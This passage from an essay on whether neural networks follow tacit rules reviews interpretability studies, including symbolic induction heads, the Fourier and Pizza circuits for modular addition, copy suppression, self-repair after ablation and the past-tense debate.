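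Their main causal test uses activation patching. It compares a prompt that follows ABA with one that follows ABB, built from the same tokens in a different order so that *ks* is the right answer to both. The ABA prompt ends in *ks ixe*, and the ABB prompt ends in *ixe ks*. The researchers copied a head's output from the ABB prompt into a run on the ABA prompt. If the head carried the answer itself, this would make no difference, because both answers are *ks*, but if it carried the role, the 	model would be pushed towards *ixe*, which is wrong for both original prompts. The score is the change in the difference between the two logits (*ixe* minus *ks*).

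A fairly small number of heads had scores too high to be due to chance. Those with high scores at the third token of each example were in early layers, and those with high scores at the end of the prompt were in middle layers. To find retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens, so that the answers differed. The retrieval heads were in later layers.

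Ablating attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 5,120 of them, supported the same conclusion. When the researchers removed heads of any of the three kinds, starting with the highest-scoring, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect.

Symbolic induction is distinct from literal copying. Across all heads, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.11 with the prefix-matching score, but 0.86 with a measure of how much a head contributes to function vectors. Function vectors are activations that can make a model perform a task when researchers add them while the model processes a prompt without examples. A model therefore handles roles with other heads, rather than by giving its ordinary induction heads a more abstract input.

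Symbolic induction heads also seem less similar to ordinary induction heads than their name suggests. An ordinary induction head matches the preceding token, so a symbolic version might match the preceding symbol. Yang and colleagues tested this with longer patterns, such as AABA and ABCB. The queries and keys correlated more strongly with a token's position in its example (0.63 and 0.73) than with the preceding symbol (0.33 and 0.29). These heads seem to find the corresponding position in earlier examples, which works well when all the examples have the same layout.

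Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. The Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models completed the patterns almost perfectly when given ten examples, and had all three kinds of head in the expected order. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed little sign of symbol abstraction heads. Size alone can't explain this, because Li and Webb trained a transformer as small as GPT-2 small to complete these patterns. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) report in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* that even a two-layer model can learn abstract templates if it trains on examples of them. GPT-2 probably didn't learn them because its ordinary training text rarely required them.

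### Whether the symbols are the same for every filler

In a classical machine, the symbol A is the same whether it stands for *ks* or *ptest*. Yang and colleagues tested whether this holds for the heads by comparing their outputs on prompts where tokens and roles varied separately. If the outputs represent only roles, two prompts with the same role should produce similar vectors whatever the tokens are. For symbolic induction heads, the observed similarities had a correlation of 0.69 with this prediction and 0.03 with the prediction that outputs represent only tokens. For symbol abstraction heads, the figures were 0.56 and 0.24, so their output retains some information about the tokens.

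The heads' outputs could still contain a common symbol alongside that information. Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell A from B in these outputs, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was right 98.6 percent of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1 percent for symbolic induction heads, so part of each vector is nearly the same whichever token fills the role. But the classifier only shows that this information is available, and later heads may also use the rest of the vector.

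The first version of the paper concluded that Yang and colleagues had probably found an approximate version of the three-stage mechanism. The extended version leaves the question open, but one of its results favours approximation. The heads' outputs represented roles less clearly on problems the model got wrong. The correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.49 for symbolic induction heads, though only from 0.52 to 0.47 for symbol abstraction heads. Smolensky would expect errors to accompany blurred symbols, but a purely classical mechanism would have no blurred symbols to explain the errors.

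A more direct test is to move the supposed symbol between prompts that share no tokens. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, did this in three smaller models, after finding the same three kinds of head in each. Wessel took the outputs of the symbolic induction heads from a prompt with ten examples and patched them into a prompt with one example, where the models do much worse. In one condition the two prompts shared tokens, and in the other they had only the rule in common. For the ABA rule, accuracy in percent was as follows:

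| Model | No patch | Patch, shared tokens | Patch, different tokens | Patch of unrelated heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |

In Llama, the signal worked equally well whatever tokens it came from, as a symbol should. In Gemma, a patch from different tokens produced 69 percent of the improvement that a patch from shared tokens did, and in Qwen 52 percent. Wessel suggests that these two models add a token-specific component to an abstract one. This resembles Smolensky's approximate constituents, which have similar effects in different contexts without being identical. Patching unrelated heads also raised Llama's accuracy somewhat, so its one-example result slightly overstates the effect. But the signal also worked about equally well in Llama when the receiving prompt had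 no examples, where the patch raised accuracy from 2.5 percent to 35.5 percent with shared tokens and 38.5 percent with different ones.

Wessel's other experiments suggest that the circuit is in place before the prompt provides any rule. When the prompt contained only two tokens and no examples, Gemma was almost always wrong, since nothing indicated which pattern to complete. Patching 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads, out of 208 heads, raised accuracy to 56 percent for ABA and 73 percent for ABB. Given the same two tokens, Gemma usually answered with the first if the patch came from an ABA prompt and the second if it came from an ABB prompt. On this account, the weights already contain the circuit for both patterns, and the examples determine whether it returns the first token or the second.

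Wessel also averaged the outputs of the relevant heads over many ABA prompts, which removes most of the token-specific information. Wessel then multiplied the resulting function vector by 25 and added it to prompts without examples. Gemma's accuracy rose from 1 percent to 86 percent, and fell back to 13 percent when Wessel ablated the retrieval heads. At its natural strength, the vector raised accuracy only to 2 percent. The experiment shows that the retrieval heads can act on a signal with most token-specific information removed, but it doesn't show that such a signal is enough under normal conditions.

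The circuit's range is also limited. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on two other tasks, applying a change such as *i j k* to *i j l* to other letters and finding synonyms or antonyms. The three stages appeared in the same order in both. Copying wasn't enough for the letter task, and MLP layers after the retrieval heads seemed to work out the next or previous letter. Wessel found that the same symbolic induction head and the same retrieval head in Gemma were the most important for both ABA patterns and letters, though the symbol abstraction heads differed.

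The symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63 across heads, so heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other. By comparison, the correlation between ABA and ABB was 0.54. A single operation for a rule such as "give the third word the same relation to its partner as in the examples" would treat both the words and the relation as variables, but Llama seems to use different heads for different relations.

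## Whether the Fourier circuit is the rule for modular addition

An induction head only has to copy a token already in the text. A sum is usually different from both inputs, so copying can't explain success at addition. The algorithm Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition can be written in a few lines of trigonometry, which makes it one of the best candidates for a rule in a trained network.

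### The task and the network

The task is to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. So 50 + 40 is 90, but 100 + 50 is 150 − 113, or 37.

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The network takes three tokens as input (the two numbers and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. Each number is a single token rather than a string of digits, and nothing in the input shows that 57 comes after 56, so the network has to learn how the numbers are related from the sums alone.

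The model trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these first and, much later, got nearly all the others right too, which a table of memorised sums could not have done.

### From numbers to angles

Suppose the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Each number then corresponds to an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the start, so there is no need to subtract 113 when a sum exceeds 112.

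The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It does this for several circles at once. For each of a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, the embedding of a number a contains

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113

At frequencies 1 and 14, the numbers occupy the same 113 points on the circle but in a different order. Consecutive numbers are next to each other at frequency 1 and 14 places apart at frequency 14.

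The next step finds the coordinates of the sum, using two standard identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network compares this point with the point for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer always gets the highest score. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these scores over the frequencies.

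The final step is easy for a network because its weights can store cos(wc) and sin(wc), which are fixed for each answer c. The middle step is harder because it multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, which a weighted sum can't do. An attention head can help because it multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the input.

The calculation is easier to follow with smaller numbers. To add 5 and 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the network would start with the points (−0.223, −0.975) for 5 and (−0.901, −0.434) for 4. The identities give

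cosine of the sum = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sine of the sum = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

These are the coordinates of 2, which is the right answer because 9 − 7 = 2. The scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

### Why the network needs several frequencies

Modulo 7, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the nearest wrong answers. Modulo 113, the points are much closer together, and the nearest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), about 0.9985, so the gap is only about 0.0015. Changing the frequency doesn't widen the gap, because 113 is prime and every frequency uses the same 113 points in a different order.

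With exact arithmetic, even a gap of 0.0015 would be enough to pick the right answer. But the network learns to give that answer a high probability, and softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. A difference of 5 makes one answer about 150 times as probable as another. To turn a gap of 0.0015 into a difference of 5, the network would have to multiply its logits by more than 3,000, and its training penalised large weights.

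Adding frequencies works better because the wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one differ from frequency to frequency. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113, a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.99. An answer that is off by 16 scores well at both frequencies (0.99 and 0.96) but scores −0.65 at frequency 52. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best of the 112 wrong answers would score 2.59. That gap is more than 1,500 times the gap at a single frequency.

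### Evidence that the network works this way

The network could have used any of 56 distinct frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that its embeddings had substantial components at only six, and that the later parts of the network used five of these. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55 percent of the size of the whole.

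They also checked that the network forms the products in the identities. For the cosine at frequency 14, the relevant combination of neurons came to about

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. Across the ten combinations, the cosine or sine of the sum accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variation. Two of the attention heads seemed to help form the products, while the other two mainly strengthened the embeddings.

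The ablations measured the network's loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, and removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. Keeping only the ten patterns in the neurons' output halved the loss, and removing only those ten made the network do worse than random guessing.

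Removing the rest of the network's output helped, as one would expect on Clark's rogue account, where other components interfere with an exact rule. But the network was already almost always right, so removing this noise mostly made it more confident in correct answers and corrected few wrong ones.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm but with different sets of three or four frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how these frequencies emerge through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which chance differences in the starting weights favour some over others.

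Similar circuits appear in quite different networks, which makes it unlikely that the algorithm is an accident of one network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the algorithm in a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, and changes the weights to confirm that the frequencies matter. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same products in a model that takes images of two numbers and generates an image of their sum. In *Assign and Add* (2026), where addition is only one part of the task, a neuron's activity closely matches a theoretical Fourier circuit.

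### What kind of rule for addition it is

The network contains no statement of how to add, so the Fourier circuit is not an explicit rule. Whether it is a tacit rule depends on how the network produces its answers, and Evans's two speakers are a helpful comparison. A list of sums modulo 113 needs 12,769 entries, whereas the Fourier network has 113 embeddings, one for each number, and combines any two by the same procedure. The embeddings are a memorised table, but Evans's articulated speaker also has to learn what each name refers to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows mathematically that shared waves can represent the whole addition table without independent entries, but adds that a network "need not implement this formula literally". This is why the evidence from activations and ablations matters.

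The circuit also has an unusual kind of causal common factor. Each frequency contributes to every sum and could in principle find the answer by itself, so the network has several copies of one procedure and adds up their scores. Ablating one copy changes the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers for every sum, whereas disabling the state for a name in Evans's speaker would remove the speaker's understanding of just the sentences that contain the name.

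The Fourier circuit's procedure differs from the one people learn at school. Someone adding 100 and 50 modulo 113 would first get 150, notice that this is too large, and subtract 113. The circuit has no separate state for 150, because 150 and 37 share the same point on each of its circles. The network's answers fit the school rule, but its causal structure mirrors another rule that gives the same answers. Quine's challenge has a fairly clear reply here, since the two rules differ in an intermediate result that researchers can look for.

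To refute Smolensky, an account would have to use the concepts of the task, and it is less clear whether this rule does. Its terms are frequencies, not digits or remainders. But the algorithm seems more foreign in equations than it is, because the sines and cosines are only a way of writing rotations as numbers, and anyone who moves the hand of a clock forward is adding by rotation.

The rule's limited range is a more serious problem. The rule is complete within its domain, because it covers all 12,769 pairs and can be stated exactly. The formula would work for 200, which has the same coordinates as 87, but the network has no embedding for 200. The network would also have trouble with a number that never appeared in training, for the same reason that Marcus's networks couldn't handle a unit that had always been off during training. Nanda and colleagues did not test this. They trained on 30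 percent of the pairs, so each number would have appeared in about 68 training pairs.

The Fourier circuit works only for the modulus it was trained on. A person who can add modulo 113 can add modulo 114 without further practice, but the network would need different frequencies and new training. In Marcus's terms, the two numbers being added are variables, but the modulus is not. The circuit is therefore a rule for one addition table. Language models have to add numbers of many lengths, so they may need a different mechanism.

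### Clock and Pizza

A network can use the same circles without following the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer added angles as described above, a method they call the Clock. Another had constant attention weights, so attention could not help with the multiplication. It was just as accurate but used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

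The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the points for a and b. The coordinates of this midpoint are

cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2) and cos(w(a−b)/2) × sin(w(a+b)/2)

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. These lines divide the circle into slices, so the network can find the sum by working out which slice the midpoint is in. For this it needs absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily compute, and it never has to multiply the inputs together. The two methods lead to different scores:

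Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2. At frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre.

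Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. When they isolated one circle at a time in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 percent. With only its main circle left, this network got 32.8 percent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4 percent right, so several circles together can compensate for the errors each makes alone. The standard transformer got every sum right with three circles.

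When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Some may have used the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' strict criterion for circular embeddings. In other networks, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained.

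If a tacit rule has to match the causes of behaviour, the Clock and Pizza networks have different rules, and a hybrid network has both. Studying one network therefore can't establish which rule another has, even if the two are equally accurate and have almost the same design.

### How the neurons double an angle

In the Pizza method, the midpoint is at half the angle of the sum, so the MLP layer has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues tried every input and showed that the layer does this, but not how. Nanda and colleagues had also described the inputs and outputs of their MLP layer without explaining how it gets from one to the other.

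Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain this step for Pizza networks. Each neuron has a main frequency and its own phase φ, a fixed amount by which it shifts the angle. Apart from the scaling factor, its contribution to the score for c is roughly

ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If there were infinitely many neurons, with phases spread evenly around the circle, their total would be an integral, the area under a curve. This integral equals exactly two thirds of cos(w(a+b−c)), the score the network needs. The real network has 512 neurons, so it approximates the area by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron, which is a standard way to compute integrals numerically.

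The explanation requires each neuron's output phase to be twice its input phase, and Yip and colleagues found that this holds almost exactly. They report that the results hold for another 150 transformers. They also found that the networks use a second frequency, twice the main one, to compensate when a and b are nearly opposite.

This is very close to what Smolensky called refinement, where the limit is a network with unlimited units. For example, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that as the number of neurons grows in a simple two-layer network whose neurons have random phases, the probability that the network gives the right sum approaches 1.

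But a network with finitely many neurons can still add correctly, because it only has to give the right answer the highest score. Errors in the rectangles don't change the answer as long as they are smaller than the gap between that score and the next highest. Smolensky's description therefore fits the steps of the algorithm better than it fits the answers, which can be right for every pair of inputs.

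### A dispute about the same networks

Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms in different networks. In a related case, two teams studied the same kind of network on the same task and disagreed about what they found.

The task generalises modular addition. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into an element of the same set, subject to conditions such as every element having an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

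In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed one algorithm for all such groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. The Fourier algorithm for modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues argued that, for rearrangements, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in the MLP layer, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the logits. When the researchers removed the product for the more important representation from the neurons, the loss rose from nearly zero to above the level expected from random guessing.

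In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked for the matrix multiplication and found it only for the simplest representation, where each matrix is a single number. They concluded that the neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that put object 5 first. A neuron adds two numbers, one for each input, which cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to the neuron's set. There are 25 sets of the form "object i is in position j", and together they identify any rearrangement. In tests on 128 networks, reversing the sign of one input's numbers reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 percent, as expected if the numbers cancel.

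Both teams could cite ablations to support their accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that each team had found real properties of individual neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. For the most common representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each matrix rearranges them in the same way that its permutation rearranges the five objects. The patterns both teams had noticed follow from this.

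Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a computer program that had to prove a minimum accuracy for a network faster than by trying every pair of inputs. The program must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves open, so a vague explanation guarantees very little. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair, while the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them.

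One weakness of the test is that a program may fail because its assumptions are too pessimistic. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results still seemed to support that explanation. An intervention can therefore seem to confirm the wrong algorithm, which matters for every circuit whose evidence comes mainly from ablation and patching.

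Both accounts turned out to be incomplete, so the dispute doesn't show that two complete rules can fit a network equally well. The newer account also doesn't settle which rule all these networks follow, because Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of them. They identified ways in which many of the others depart from the account.

### One algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock, Pizza and coset circuits are versions of the same algorithm. They compare this algorithm with the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

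This doesn't work directly for 113, which is prime. But each frequency still narrows down the answer, because it gives high scores only to numbers near the right one on its circle. At frequency 14, the nearest wrong answers are off by 8, and at frequency 35 they are off by 42. With enough frequencies, only the right answer scores high on every circle. McCracken and colleagues call each group of nearby numbers on a circle an approximate coset. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable gap between the right answer's score and the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

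McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on transformers and MLPs with one to four layers. In the MLPs, they could replace every neuron with simple waves and keep 100 percent accuracy. The deeper transformers also needed waves that depend on the sum of the inputs. It is unclear how these results fit with the many non-circular networks that Zhong and colleagues found. One difference is that Zhong and colleagues sorted networks by their embeddings, while McCracken and colleagues examined the neurons.

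McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but the abstract rule is shared by more networks only because it specifies less, so it also predicts less. For example, the Pizza algorithm predicts that a Pizza network with a single circle will fail when the inputs are nearly opposite, and the abstract rule doesn't. On Davies's definition, a network could tacitly follow both the abstract rule and a more specific one, if its causal structure mirrors each at the right level of detail.

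A network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses every available frequency. Adding embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

### Many explanations of one network

Different levels of description can be compatible, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that conflict in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these formulas have different intermediate steps.

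The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, so there were more than 45,000 explanations in all. Larger networks usually had more explanations, and no network in this set of experiments had exactly one.

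Part of the problem is that a circuit may compute XOR by itself without the full network relying on it. Davies's criterion should rule out such circuits. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out.

Another test changes a network's internal states and checks whether the network responds as a proposed algorithm would. However, two algorithms for XOR both passed perfectly in the same network, and there were 159 ways to match them to its units. So Quine's challenge can arise again even after researchers have looked inside the network.

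XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation can easily fit them all by accident. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic functions at once, at least up to four functions. The Fourier algorithm has to fit 12,769 inputs and predict 113 logits for each, which makes an accidental fit much less likely, though it may still not be the only explanation. Its closest known alternative, the Pizza algorithm, predicts different logits for the same sums, so researchers can tell which of the two a particular network uses.

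## Whether graded and context-dependent execution disqualifies a rule

A rule in a classical program either fires or doesn't, and nothing in a transformer works quite like this. Softmax never gives a match all of a head's attention, and other components change the same logits. How strongly an induction head promotes *seven* after *lamp* therefore depends on the length of the text, the other components and the stage of training. Such gradedness doesn't by itself show that a system has no rules, though connectionists have taken it as a sign of that. If copying weakens equally for every token, the head may still be applying one operation to all of them. Variation that depends on which token is being copied is stronger evidence against a rule.

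### How a longer text weakens a match

Suppose a text has n tokens and one position matches. The match scores s more than each of the other n − 1 positions, which all score the same. Softmax then gives the match

weight = e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

Every extra token adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top, so the weight falls as the text grows:

| Tokens in the text | s = 5 | s = 10 | s = 15 |
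|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.9997 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.997 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

If a head's attention score for the matching token is 10 higher than for every other token, it copies sharply in a short text and weakly in a long one, although its matrices are the same in both. In a text of n tokens, the match gets half of the head's attention when this gap is ln(n − 1), which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000.

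Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^s turns it into 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = s − ln(n − 1). This is the same S-shaped curve that gives the probability of a unit turning on in Smolensky's network for electrical circuits. A longer text lowers x, and so lowers the weight. With 1,000 tokens, raising the gap from 10 to 11 changes the weight only from 0.96 to 0.98, so the head acts almost like a switch. With 100,000 tokens, the same change roughly doubles the weight, from 0.18 to 0.37.

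The head can still copy the right token at a low weight. Suppose that full attention to *seven* would raise its logit by 6. At a weight of 0.96, the head multiplies the odds of *seven* against an unaffected token by about 310, and at 0.18 by about 3. The rest of its attention goes to thousands of positions with many different tokens, so *seven* will usually still get the largest boost. But other components can easily outweigh a boost that small.

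Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that some dilution of attention is unavoidable in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. Its attention scores are bounded, so every softmax weight must fall below any given threshold once the text is long enough. They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. The head focused sharply on the right item at that size, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the number of items.

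How soon this matters depends on the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. A head with a spread of 5.7 can give at most about 7 percent of its attention to any one of 4,000 positions. But the widest spread in the larger model was 32.7, enough in principle to keep 99 percent of the attention on one match among a trillion tokens, so the theorem hardly limits such a head in practice. These figures cover heads of every kind, however, and the gap between a match's score and the next-highest score can be much smaller than the spread.

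*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) also shows that softmax needs a gap that grows with the logarithm of the length. It compares softmax with α-entmax, a function that can give low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero. If the number of matches stays fixed, the gap α-entmax needs doesn't depend on the length. In principle, a head could compare the same queries and keys under either function, and would look like an all-or-nothing rule under α-entmax and a graded tendency under softmax. The dilution comes from how the head turns scores into weights and affects *lamp* and *quartz* equally, so by Marcus's definition it doesn't disqualify the head's operation as a rule.

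### Heads that oppose copying

Other components can outweigh even a sharply focused head, and some of them specifically work against copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, analysed one such head, L10H7 in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components promote "love" because it has already occurred. L10H7 responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This usually helps, since the model would otherwise be overconfident. Removing the head's direct effect on the logits made the model underconfident.

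McDougall and colleagues used the weights to check how uniformly the head attends to predicted tokens and suppresses them across the vocabulary. When the model is about to predict a token, the head attends most strongly to that same token in 95.7 percent of cases, and 84.7 percent of tokens are among the ten the head suppresses most when it attends to them. The researchers then deleted everything the head does except these two steps, and what was left reproduced 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions in ordinary text.

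L10H7 therefore comes close to following its own rule, which is to lower the logit of x if the model is about to predict x and x has already occurred. The rule has a variable, but it also has exceptions, and the researchers could not say exactly when or how strongly the head would act. On repeated random sequences, L10H7 opposes induction more than any other head in GPT-2 small. The final logit of a repeated token can thus combine the opposing effects of two mechanisms, each of which does much the same thing for almost any token. Someone who saw only the combined effect might well conclude that the model had no rule about repetition.

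In earlier studies of narrow tasks, this head seemed to work against the correct answer. Copy suppression explains those results without assuming that the head does something different on each task, though some other heads do seem to change function between tasks.

### Heads that change their role

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. In each of 12 models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they took the top 2 percent of heads on the test for each kind. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. The two kinds are still related, since in most models the function-vector heads scored higher on the induction test than about 90 to 95 percent of all heads.

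How these heads develop during training may explain the connection. In public training snapshots of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the opposite direction.

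They consider two explanations. Induction might be an early, simpler version of the later mechanism, which replaces it because it works better. Or a single head might carry out both operations, with its induction score falling only because its attention becomes more varied. The first explanation doesn't account for why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The second is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still substantially hurt performance.

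A head can change roles during training or between contexts and still implement a rule. If replacement is right, a head can follow one rule at step 5,000 and another at step 100,000, just as a programmer can rewrite a subroutine. If one head does both, its role depends on the context, so it would be a mistake to identify the rule with the head. Davies's test requires only that one mechanism handle all the cases of a rule, and that mechanism can also do other things. A computer, for example, can use the same adder for prices and for memory addresses.

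### Compensation for a missing part

The effect of removing a component also depends on how the rest of the network responds. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. In the examples they examined, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout as a general explanation because their model was trained without it. Dropout randomly switches units off during training, which might teach a network to cope with damage.

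Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from language models processing ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found such repair in many models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

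Some of this repair requires no backup mechanism. Before a transformer converts its final vector into logits, it divides the vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the vector smaller, so the division enlarges what remains, including other components' support for the same answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 percent of the repair. Copy suppression also produces repair as a by-product, because L10H7 suppresses a name less when other heads stop promoting it. In the indirect-object task, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the repair to L10H7 and a similar head.

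Self-repair weakens the evidence from ablation, but it doesn't show that the ablated head wasn't following a rule. L10H7 contributes to repair because the condition of its own rule no longer holds. Induction heads may be easier to study by ablation. Rushing and Nanda mention that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, though they call this observation anecdotal.

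### Three signatures from the past-tense debate

The dispute over the English past tense produced a more systematic way to tell rules from connections. Pinker and his colleagues held that people form regular past tenses by a rule and retrieve irregular ones from memory. *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (McClelland and Patterson, 2002) replied by identifying three predictions of this theory. Children should acquire the rule suddenly, it should apply to every verb regardless of sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to remove it separately from the memory for exceptions. A connectionist network should instead learn gradually, respond to sound and meaning, and use one system for all verbs.

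McClelland and Patterson argued that the human evidence favoured the network on every count. In data on a boy named Adam, use of the regular ending rose from 24 to 44 percent over a six-month period. Defenders of the rule had cited a rise from 0 to 100 percent within three months in the same data, but the 100 percent was based on eight observations. People were more likely to use *frinked* as the past tense of the invented verb *frink* when the context suggested blinking than when it suggested drinking. Ten patients with brain damage had seemed worse at regular verbs than irregular ones, but they were no worse at producing them when the test words were equally hard to pronounce.

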